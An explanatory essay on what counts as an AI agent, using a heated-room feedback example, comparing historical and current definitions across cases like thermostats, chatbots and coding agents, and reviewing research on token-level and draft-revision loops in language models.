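# What Counts as an AI Agent: Language Models, Feedback Loops and the Systems Built from Them

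## What are a language model, a feedback loop and an agent?

An AI agent, as engineers mostly use the term, is a running system that acts on something outside itself, takes in the result and uses it to choose its next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. When a user describes a fault in a program, the system opens the files, changes some lines and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it changes more lines. Both products contain a language model, the same kind of component that writes a chatbot's answers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the step from chatbot to agent as a move from answering questions to completing tasks.

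In everyday talk, "the agent" can mean the language model or the whole product. The model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities, while the product is a process that may run for hours and changes files. Understanding how the model becomes part of the product requires a little probability and a little control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots.

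### The language model

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text that goes into it is its context. The position paper *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that maps a prompt to a probability distribution over possible replies. The prompt and each reply can be any sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to a maximum length. A program draws one reply from the distribution.

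The function that a trained network computes in one go is smaller than that. It maps the context to a probability for each token that could come next:

context → p(next token | context), one number per token in the vocabulary, all adding up to 1

A program gets a whole reply from a language model by repeatedly drawing a token from the model's output probabilities, adding it to the context and calling the model again. Suppose the context is "The kettle is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The output might be 0.50 for "hot", 0.30 for "on", 0.19 for "empty" and 0.01 for "purple". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the output has the same form. It is a list of numbers rather than an action, and other software has to do something with it.

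The numbers the model outputs depend on its weights, the values (often many billions of them) that training adjusted. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. A company can train the model further, but that produces a new set of weights and so a new function.

So the same context gives the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. The reply may still vary, because the program draws it at random. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. If a chatbot uses a name from ten messages ago, the software around the model has sent all ten messages again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that as a Codex conversation grows, so does the text that goes into the model at each call. Every model has a context window, which limits the combined number of tokens that go in and come out. An agent might make hundreds of requests to other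 programs before it answers the user, which could use up the whole window.

Longer-term memory works the same way. The software that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents keeps information between sessions and copies it into the standing instructions at the start of the context. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) can call the model alone a "stateless text-completion engine", even though users may feel that the finished product remembers them.

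### A room, a heater and a thermometer

"Stateless" borrows a word from the study of dynamical systems. The state of a system is the information that, together with whatever acts on the system from now on, settles what it will do. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes over time. A heated room will do as an example. Its state is a single number, the temperature T, and its rule is

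T(next) = T − 0.1 × (T − outside) + u

At each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and gains u degrees from the heater.

With the heater fixed at u = 1, the room gains 1 degree per step. If it is 10 degrees outside and 20 inside, the room also loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree per step, so it stays at 20. If the outside temperature then falls to 0, the room loses 2 degrees in the first step and still gains only 1. It keeps cooling until it reaches 10 degrees, where the loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree per step matches the gain. Engineers call this arrangement open loop because the heater's output affects the room's temperature but doesn't depend on it.

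Now add a thermometer and let its reading set the heater:

u = 1 + 0.5 × (20 − T)

The rule gives the old setting of 1 at 20 degrees and adds half a unit of heat for each degree below 20. The room is now the environment of the heating system, the heater setting is its action, the thermometer reading is its observation, and the rule that turns the reading into a setting is the controller. This arrangement is a closed loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site of a control textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of dynamical systems that influence each other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle, and open when something breaks the cycle.

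When it is 0 degrees outside, putting the controller's rule into the room's rule gives T(next) = 0.4 × T + 11. The temperature stops changing at T = 11 / 0.6, or about 18.3 degrees.

| Step after the cold arrives | Room, fixed heater | Room, with feedback | Heater setting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 18.4 | 1.78 |
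| 5 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 18.3 | 1.83 |
| In the long run | 10.0 | 18.3 | 1.83 |

Both rooms lose one degree in the first step, because the thermometer still reads 20 when the cold arrives and the controller has nothing to react to. After that, their temperatures diverge. The return path from room to heater supplies only one number per step, the current temperature. The controller has no forecast or outdoor thermometer, and its formula has no term for the weather. It doesn't need one, because anything that cools the room eventually shows up in the reading.

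In theory, one could do better by measuring the outside temperature and setting u = 0.1 × (20 − outside). At 0 degrees outside, this gives u = 2, and the room stays at exactly 20. But this method requires an outdoor thermometer, and the 0.1 has to be right. If someone leaves a window open and the room loses heat twice as fast, the forecasting heater stays at 2 and the room cools to 10 degrees. The feedback heater turns itself up and holds the room at about 15.7, which is still uncomfortable but partly corrects for a problem nobody had planned for. *Control Theory Tutorial* explains that an open loop cannot correct for disturbances, whereas a closed loop can often push the error back towards zero.

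Feedback pushes the error towards zero, but not necessarily all the way. The room in the example stays 1.7 degrees too cold permanently, because holding 20 degrees in this weather takes a setting of 2, and the rule gives a setting of only 1 when the room is at 20. Some error has to remain to produce the extra heat. The standard remedy, given in FBSwiki, is to take past errors into account as well. If the controller sums all the errors so far and adds a tenth of the total to its setting, the room returns to 20. The controller now has a state of its own, the running total.

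Feedback can also do harm. Changing the 0.5 in the original rule to 2 makes the heater react four times as strongly. The room's temperature then goes from 20 to 19, 20.1, 18.9 and 20.2, with the swings growing by a tenth each step until the heater reaches its limits.

The last variation on this room matters most for language models. If the thermometer jams at 20 under the original feedback rule, the controller still computes 1 + 0.5 × (20 − 20) = 1 at every step, and the room drifts down to 10 degrees, exactly as it did with the fixed heater. The working and broken systems use the same formula, and differ only in whether the temperature reading fed into it depends on what the heater has done to the room.

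Like that formula, a language model is a fixed function from input to output. A program that asks a model to correct faulty code and saves the answer without running it is open loop. If the program runs the tests and puts the error messages into the model's next context, the loop is closed, without any change to the model's weights. The similarity is in how the parts are connected and shouldn't be taken much further, because a model's function doesn't fit on one line and an error message can't be subtracted from a goal to get a number.

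### The parts of an agent, and the question

A present-day agent of this kind consists of a model, a harness and a set of tools, and it works in an environment. The harness, which some call a scaffold, is ordinary software around the model. It builds the context, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and ends the run. Tools are the actions that the harness makes available. In the system that *Agents' Last Exam* documents, they include reading, writing and searching files, running commands, searching the web and fetching pages, and starting or stopping other agents. The environment is whatever those tools can reach and report on, such as a folder of code or a website. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, describes the harness as engineering around the model rather than modification of it, and cites Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude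 Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Macedo also warns that the word is loose, since "harness" is an older name for software that tests other software, and researchers still use it for the programs that score models on benchmarks.

Which of these parts, or which whole, is the agent?

The literature doesn't use the word "agent" consistently. Some sources apply it to the harness. OpenAI lists managing the context window among the agent's responsibilities, although that is the harness's job, and InfoQ's news report *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) introduces the Codex harness with the words "Like all AI agents". Other sources write as if the model becomes the agent. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), for instance, says that a harness "turns a stateless language model into a functional agent". A third usage reserves the word for the combination of model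 and harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that "A raw model is not an agent" and gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness.

Guo and colleagues also define a language-model agent as a pair, a model and a harness, which describes how people build the system. But they add that the system is an agent because it keeps up a loop with its environment in pursuit of a goal. The loop requires the environment, but they don't count the environment as part of the agent.

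The engineering sense of the word follows that second idea. **An agent is a system that pursues a task in a closed loop with an environment, choosing its next action based on what it has observed.** By this definition, a single call to a model is not an agent, and neither is a fixed script that runs the same steps regardless of their results, however many times it calls a model.

Some systems are hard to classify. Liu and colleagues discuss one that helps a user phrase a message, and they count it as a language agent. One module lists advice, another drafts candidate messages, others profile the audience and simulate its reactions, and the last chooses one of the drafts. But data flows through the modules in one direction, and the audience's reactions are simulated. Under the engineering definition, this system is a workflow, meaning that its calls to the model follow a path a programmer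 fixed in advance. If the user sent the message and the real reply shaped the next one, the modules would be part of a closed loop.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition. It describes an agent as a process that can include many model calls and external actions, and a single call as the "degenerate special case" in which the process stops after one answer. The difference matters little as long as everyone knows which definition is being used.

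The engineering sense is only a working definition, and some people reject it. Some hold that a trained model can be an agent by itself. They can cite Guo and colleagues, who describe developers increasingly training planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, so that less of the agent's behaviour comes from the software outside the model. Others say that a loop is not nearly enough to make something an agent. The heater with its thermometer acts on a room, observes the result and adjusts. If holding 20 degrees counts as pursuing a task, the heater is an agent under this definition, and many people would take that as a reason to ask for a better one.

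## What do the main definitions of an agent require?

The dispute over the heater is older than software agents. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) explained purpose in both machines and animals in terms of feedback. They didn't use the word "agent", but most later definitions of an agent contain some version of their idea. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

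### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out of it, and ignored its internal structure. They divided behaviour step by step:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as heading for a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies. A roulette wheel doesn't, and neither does a clock, which runs in an orderly way but has no final position to reach.
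- Purposeful behaviour is feedback behaviour if signals from the goal modify it along the way.
- Feedback behaviour is predictive if it allows for where the goal will be. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the spot where the mouse is about to be.

They use "feedback" to mean negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour, as in the heated room. They recognise that such corrections can overshoot, and compare a machine with badly damped feedback to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

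The central claim of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own scheme, which has a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. One example is a snake striking at a frog, which the paper counts as purposeful even though the strike is too fast for the snake's nerves to carry a correction. The paper's next sentence softens the claim, requiring only that some signals from the goal arrive at some time. The snake meets this requirement because it looked at the frog before it struck, but the claim now requires only information about the target beforehand, not correction. Another of the paper's examples, a machine that someone has aimed at a light although it can't detect light, doesn't meet even this weaker requirement.

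A model that rewrites faulty code in a single call resembles the snake, with information at the start and no correction afterwards.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" keeps the strict requirement for behaviour it calls "teleological", which must be controlled by the remaining error, meaning the difference between the current state and the goal. A thermostat's behaviour is teleological in this sense. The philosopher Richard Taylor later objected that the essay's notion of purpose is far too broad.

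### The agents of the 1990s

The word "agent" came into artificial intelligence later. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its first indexed use to a 1973 paper on programs that play a role according to a script, and reports a rapid increase in its use in the 1990s.

In *Artificial life meets entertainment*, Maes (1995) defined "autonomous agents" as computer systems that sense and act on their own in a complex, changing environment, and in doing so achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. The goal therefore comes from the designer, whereas Rosenblueth and his co-authors treated it as something an observer could read into behaviour. Maes's definition also requires a complex environment, a condition that the temperature of one room hardly meets.

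Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion has four parts:

- autonomy, or operating without direct human intervention and with some control over one's own actions and internal state
- social ability, or communicating with other agents and perhaps with people
- reactivity, or perceiving the environment and responding to changes in time
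- pro-activeness, or taking the initiative in pursuit of goals rather than only responding

A thermostat is reactive, but it has no social ability and it's hard to see it taking the initiative. Wooldridge and Jennings describe one kind of program that does meet the definition, the softbot, or software robot. It acts by issuing operating system commands, such as one that moves a file, and senses by issuing others, such as one that lists a folder's contents. Thirty years later, coding agents work in much the same way, with a language model choosing the commands.

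On the stronger notion, people also describe or build the system using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as belief and intention. But anything can be described this way. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss a light switch that "believes" someone wants current and so supplies it. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but it's useless because anyone who understands the switch has a simpler explanation. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs such terms. This criterion is very different from having a feedback loop, because it makes agency depend partly on what other descriptions of the system are available.

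Russell and Norvig use a much broader definition in a textbook chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*. Anything counts as an agent if one can describe it as having sensors that pick up its surroundings and actuators that change them. They accept that a pocket calculator then qualifies, since it "chooses" to display 4 after perceiving 2 + 2 =, but add that viewing it as an agent does little to help anyone understand calculators. They intend the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

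Their distinction between the agent function and the agent program is more useful here. The agent function is a mathematical mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and the agent program is the concrete implementation that computes it. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, each clean or dirty. It perceives which square it's on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. A table of the function needs 4 rows for histories of one percept, 16 for histories of two and more than a million for histories of ten. The program has two short rules: suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other square.

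The program also needs an architecture to run on. *The Structure of Agents (Russell Norvig)*, Alex's reading notes on the chapter, gives the formula agent = architecture + program. The architecture is a computing device with sensors and actuators. It passes percepts to the program, runs the program and sends the chosen actions to the actuators.

A language model has roughly the form of Russell and Norvig's agent function, since it takes in a history and outputs probabilities for the possible choices. On their account the function alone is not an agent, because something also has to gather the percepts and carry out the actions. In a present-day system the harness does both, which are the architecture's jobs in their terms. But the harness also decides which parts of the history go into the context, and that affects which action comes out. The agent program therefore consists of the model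 and a good part of the harness.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Their test case was a payroll program. They proposed that an autonomous agent is a system that is within an environment, and that senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses later. A designer can build in this agenda.

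A payroll program fails this definition for two reasons. The salaries it calculates don't normally change what it reads next, and it runs once, then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, although Franklin and Graesser think one that watches and corrects as the user types might pass. A thermostat passes, which they admit is odd but accept as one of the risks of defining anything.

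They also hold that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. For example, a robot whose only sense is vision is not an agent in the dark. Likewise, the room's heating system stops being an agent under their definition when the thermometer jams.

### The programmer or the model

None of these definitions distinguishes between steps that a programmer set and steps that a model selects, though a system containing a language model can have both. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering post from December 2024, makes this its main distinction. A workflow follows a path fixed by the programmer, whereas in an agent, large language models (LLMs) "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", which is confusing because workflows aren't agents under its own definition.

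Some systems that Anthropic classifies as workflows are quite flexible. In routing, a model classifies a request, such as a refund or a technical problem, and the program sends it down the matching branch. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks the task into subtasks that the programmer doesn't know in advance. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call drafts something, another criticises it, and the process repeats. Anthropic counts this last pattern as a workflow even though it has a loop, so a loop can't be what separates agents from workflows in its definition.

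In the post, Anthropic also describes it as crucial for an agent to get feedback, or "ground truth", from the environment at each step, for example by running code. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, describes agents as keeping dynamic control over their decisions and adapting to feedback from the environment.

In a 2024 definition for the software company LangChain, quoted by Bent, Chase describes an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. Control flow is the order in which the application's parts run. The model's control is the only criterion, so the definition, taken literally, includes routers.

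Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives the most compact definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal implies a stopping condition. Willison decided against specifying that a user sets the goal, because a model can now set the goal for a sub-agent. He also doesn't require a separate memory, because the earlier steps in the conversation already provide a short-term one.

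Willison claims agreement only among engineers who build with language models. He had reason to be cautious, because he had collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. He also complains that OpenAI used "agent" for systems that work independently, for a product that operates a web browser and for a programming library, and that business people often mean a replacement for an employee.

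Within that group, later evidence mostly supports him. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a program that loops, with a model deciding the next steps on each pass. But researchers as a whole still have no widely accepted definition and disagree about which capabilities qualify, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that appeared a year after Willison's post.

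### Minimum requirements and degrees

One response to this disagreement is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Bent combines a scale with minimum requirements. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals that adapt to the environment, planning and acting over several steps. It must also keep a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

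Above that threshold, Bent grades systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (roughly, keeping track of things over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent prefers to call the resulting profile "agenticness", to distinguish it from the philosophical idea of agency. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner gets threshold grades for interaction and goals but intermediate ones for temporal coherence and autonomy, because it stores maps and returns to its charger by itself. A personal assistant based on a language model gets the same grades as the vacuum cleaner for temporal coherence and autonomy, but higher ones for interaction and goals.

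Bent acknowledges that these grades are illustrations rather than measurements. The threshold is also less clear than it looks, because Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly for not learning, even though learning isn't a minimum requirement. The vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, and it can't improve with experience either.

Guo and colleagues give a functional definition with no scale of agency. It lists five operations that an agent organises around a task: perception, maintaining state, reasoning and decision-making, action, and adapting to feedback. The system can use hand-written rules, reinforcement learning or a language model. The definition excludes single model calls, static retrieval systems and fixed scripts that don't change their behaviour as observations change.

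### Five definitions and five cases

Here is how some of these definitions apply to particular systems. The thermostat is the simple one from the heated-room example. The chatbot has no tools, but its software sends the whole conversation to the model at each turn. The pipeline uses one model call to write advertising copy and another to translate it. The coding agent edits files, runs tests and continues until it stops itself or reaches a limit. A dagger (†) marks a verdict given in the source, at least for that kind of system. The other verdicts are inferences from the source's wording.

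| | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Anthropic | Bent | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes† | No | No | Arguable |
| Single model call | Yes, trivially | No | No | No† | No† |
| Chatbot | Yes | Arguable | No | No† | Probably not |
| Fixed pipeline | Yes, trivially | No | No† | No | No† |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes† | Probably | Yes† |

The thermostat divides the definitions most evenly. It has a sensor and an actuator, which is all that Russell and Norvig require, and Molloy's lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* (2019) list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Franklin and Graesser accept it because the heat it releases changes its next reading. Anthropic's definition excludes it only because that definition covers systems that contain language models. Bent's excludes it for a more substantial reason, because a thermostat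 reacts to the latest reading, has a fixed target and doesn't plan. It plainly has the loop in Guo and colleagues' definition, but it is unclear whether one subtraction and one multiplication amount to reasoning, and whether a controller that keeps no record maintains state.

Only Russell and Norvig's definition counts a single model call as an agent, with the context as the percept and the reply as the action. They would presumably find this description as unhelpful as calling a calculator an agent. Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes the call because its reply doesn't affect what it later senses, and Anthropic's does because there is no process for the model to direct. Bent rules out models that handle each input independently, and Guo and colleagues list single-shot calls among the things that aren't agents.

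The chatbot is harder to classify. It qualifies as an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, which counts keystrokes as sensory input and displaying text as an action. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the answer depends largely on whether the user counts as the environment. If so, the chatbot affects what it later senses, because its replies influence what the user types next. But Franklin and Graesser also hold that an agent doesn't need anyone else to feed it input or use its output, and a chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it. The chatbot is not an agent under Anthropic's definition, because the model writes one reply per turn and has no tools to direct.

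Bent excludes simple chatbots because they have no meaningful effect on their environment and no persistent state. The model itself keeps no state, but the whole product arguably does, because its software stores the conversation. Guo and colleagues contrast chat interfaces with agents that complete tasks, so they would probably exclude chatbots too, though a chatbot that remembers the conversation and adjusts to complaints performs at least some of their five operations. Product descriptions often don't help. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) observes that some are so vague that a system that only answers prompts might or might not qualify.

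Russell and Norvig's definition includes the pipeline, like the single call, simply because it has an input and an output. Franklin and Graesser's excludes it, as it does a payroll program. The second call reads the first call's output, but the environment hasn't changed that output in between. Anthropic uses this example of copywriting and translation to illustrate a workflow, and Guo and colleagues would class it as a fixed script. Bent's definition excludes it because it returns a text and stops, with no lasting effect or adaptation. That definition could include the pipeline if it updated a database, tracked the results and adjusted its plan to them, since Bent doesn't require a model to choose the order of the steps.

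The coding agent is the only case on which all five definitions broadly agree. Bent's entry is "probably" because Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the implementation. A coding agent changes files and revises its approach over many steps, so it meets the requirements on effects and goals. Its state persists from call to call within a run, but what persists between runs depends on what the harness saves.

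### Two requirements that come apart

The coding agent satisfies so many definitions because it meets two requirements. It receives the results of its actions, and the model, rather than the programmer, determines its next step. A system can meet either requirement without the other.

Suppose a programmer writes a repair program that tests each correction from a model and sends any error messages back to the model, for up to five attempts. The model writes every correction, but it can't choose to read another file, skip the tests or ask the user a question. Under Anthropic's definition, this is a workflow because the programmer fixed the path in advance. It's also an agent under the engineering definition, because the test results shape the next attempt.

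The *Risks and Controls* glossary has the same problem. It uses the cycle of context, action and observation to distinguish agents from workflows, but the repair program goes through exactly that cycle.

Now take a system in which a model receives a task and writes twelve commands, and the software runs them all without showing the model any results. If the third command fails, the other nine run anyway. Chase's definition seems to cover this system because a model decided its control flow, but Franklin and Graesser's doesn't because the system never senses the effects of its actions.

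Animals provide examples too. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest. The female sphex wasp does a little better. She drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow and comes back out for the caterpillar. If an entomologist has moved the caterpillar a few inches, she drags it back and checks inside again, even after dozens of repetitions. She responds to the caterpillar's new position, but only by going back to an earlier step of the same routine. Her behaviour has the same structure as the repair program, except that evolution shaped it instead of a programmer.

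The two requirements need different checks. One can test whether results affect later actions by replacing a real result with a different one, such as a passing test with a failing one, and seeing whether those actions change. To find out who chooses the steps, one has to read the code and see which sequences it allows. The translation pipeline allows one sequence, and a router with four branches allows four. A model that can pick any of six tools at each of ten steps has about 60 million possible sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could write for each tool.

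So how much the model chooses varies between systems, and the programmer usually keeps some control, if only by setting the maximum number of steps. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes the distinction as one between a script and a policy, and notes that many real systems mix the two. A company might hard-code the steps for checking a customer's identity and leave the rest of the support case to the model.

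Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, but warns that they are more expensive and that their errors can compound. For well-defined tasks it prefers workflows because they are more predictable, and often a single well-prepared call is enough. Returning results to the model within a fixed procedure, as in the repair program, is a smaller change than letting the model choose the procedure. A coding agent differs from a single model call in both ways, so if the agent scores higher in an experiment, the score alone can't show which change helped.

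## Is a language model on its own static, or does it already contain a loop?

The usual argument that a language model on its own is not an agent has three premises: the function it computes is fixed, it keeps nothing between calls, and it receives no information about the effects of its output. For example, if a model's reply contains a faulty command and someone loses a file by running it, the model does not change.

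These premises are all true, but only the last, that no observation comes back, excludes the bare model from being an agent in the engineering sense. The heater's rule is also fixed and without memory, yet it works in a closed loop, so a function with those properties can be the controller of an agent.

Those who think the model already contains a loop can reply that each new token goes back into the context, so output becomes input within a single answer. People therefore always use the function together with a sampler, the small program that draws the tokens, and the two form a dynamical system.

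### The token loop

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, write the rule down. The state x(t) is the whole sequence of tokens at step t. At each step, someone outside can supply a token u(t) or leave the step to the model:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), if someone supplies a token

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′, with x′ drawn from p(next token | x(t)), if no one does

The plus sign means "append". This state is a list that gains one token at each step and keeps all the earlier ones, whereas the state of the heated room was a single number that changed at each step. The heater and the weather act on the room at the same time, but each new token comes either from outside or from the model.

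Written this way, prompting is a control problem. A text y is reachable from a starting text x₀ if some input leads the system from x₀ to y. Writing y into the context doesn't count. In the earlier example, "purple" had a probability of 0.01 after "The kettle is". It's reachable if some prompt placed before those words makes the model continue with "purple". The system is controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can check that for all texts, so Bhargava and colleagues use a statistical version. They take a given set of starting texts and targets and ask in what share ε of cases no prompt of at most k tokens works.

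They searched for such prompts automatically with three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which always chose the most probable next token. The starting texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from the Wikitext dataset. In more than 97% of 5,000 cases, the search found a prompt of ten tokens or fewer that made the model produce the token that really came next in the passage. For the 75 tokens that a model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the targets came from the whole vocabulary, the search succeeded with Falcon-7b in only 46% of cases, but these included some of the least likely tokens, which took four prompt tokens or fewer. The failures don't prove that the other tokens were unreachable, because the search can miss a prompt that exists.

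Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. Part of the layer's output comes from the fixed text and part from the prompt. If the fixed text's part has a component perpendicular to the target that is larger than k × γ, where γ depends mainly on the weights and the fixed text, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. A longer prompt can therefore cancel a larger component, at least within one layer.

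All the search results concern a single output token, and the paper leaves chatbots, tools and longer reasoning to future work. It also treats the model as the system being controlled, like the room in the heating example, and the writer of the prompt as the controller. Being a dynamical system is a weak property, since the room with the fixed heater is one too and still gets cold.

The term "closed loop" can hide the difference between a system getting its output back and getting the result of that output back. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Worley, 2024) defines a closed-loop system as one whose outputs return as inputs, which seems to cover any model that writes more than one token. Reynolds objected in a comment that a model whose outputs return to its context is "merely an autoregressive system". On Reynolds's definition, a loop closes only if an evaluation of the output against some objective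 comes back. That is slightly too strict, because a thermometer returns only a temperature, and the controller compares it with 20 degrees. But Reynolds is right to distinguish outputs from their results. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* relies on the same distinction when it describes open-loop systems as unable to change their plans based on the results of their actions.

### How one token changes the rest

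The token loop is still a real loop, in which a small change can have large effects. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied it in chain-of-thought text, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and removed chance by always taking the most probable token. They compared runs of the same prompt after adding a random disturbance of size 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the vectors that represent the prompt inside the network. That is close to one rounding step in the 16-bit arithmetic they used.

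At first, both runs produce identical text. The disturbance is present only in the network's internal numbers, where it may shrink. At some step it changes which of two tokens is chosen in one run. The model then has different text in its context in each run, and the runs quickly diverge. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. Small rounding differences in hardware could therefore change most of a long answer.

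Jaca and colleagues then limited how many preceding tokens the model could use. When each token could draw only on itself, the runs never separated. With a very short window, they separated almost at once. With a medium window, they never separated, because identical tokens filled the window and pushed the altered prompt out of range before it changed any token choice. With a long window, the runs separated, but later. It's hard to explain this unless the disturbance travels through the earlier positions in the text, as the dynamical-system view implies.

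The experiment is good evidence that generation in the model tested is sensitive to small changes, but weaker evidence that it is chaotic in the strict sense, despite the word "chaos" in the paper's title. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearby runs grows roughly as e^(λt), with λ greater than zero. Jaca and colleagues instead saw sudden jumps, which exponential curves generally fitted poorly, so they also counted the tokens until the two runs first differed. They made these whole-run comparisons on one small model.

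### The draft loop

A program can also wait for a finished text and send it back to the model with an instruction to revise it. If P stands for the model and the instruction together, the rule is

T(n+1) = P(T(n))

where T(n) is the nth draft. In the token loop, the whole text so far stays in the state. Here the program may throw away everything except the latest draft.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times, working from the latest version each time. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The wording mostly went back and forth instead of moving further and further from the original. In a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini used "safeguard" in round 7, "protection" in round 8 and "safeguard" in round 9.

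To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier, using edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the average distance, so it equals 1 if every version is identical to the one two rounds before. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3 70B, whose cycle was relatively weak, scored 0.60. The even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered ones, and the two groups visibly differed, so the texts were alternating. The score alone could not show this, because a text that had stopped changing would also score 1.

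In dynamical systems terms, the pair of versions is an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B, so a model that has just produced B from A can easily return to A. They found similar cycles when models polished texts or translated them back and forth.

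The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the instructions varied and when four different models alternated. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, although swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Part of the effect may come from the procedure, which drew ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

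In another variation, the program sent the previous version along with the current one and asked for a text that differed from both. The cycle of two became a cycle of three. The model was still the same kind of fixed function, but the behaviour of the whole system changed because the program returned more of the earlier text to the model.

The instruction matters at least as much. Tacheny (*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, 2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for 50 steps, starting from one sentence about the power of music to connect people. One prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence with exactly the same meaning. The other asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Tacheny turned each sentence into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, on a scale adjusted to human judgements.

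| | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | settles near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable groups of sentences | yes | none |

Tacheny describes the rewriting loop as convergent and the negation loop as exploratory, and concludes that the prompt controls which kind occurs. Two prompts and one starting sentence are limited evidence for that conclusion. Tacheny also calls the exploratory loop "unbounded", which can't be literally true because all the vectors have length 1 and so lie on a sphere. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the loop didn't settle within 50 steps.

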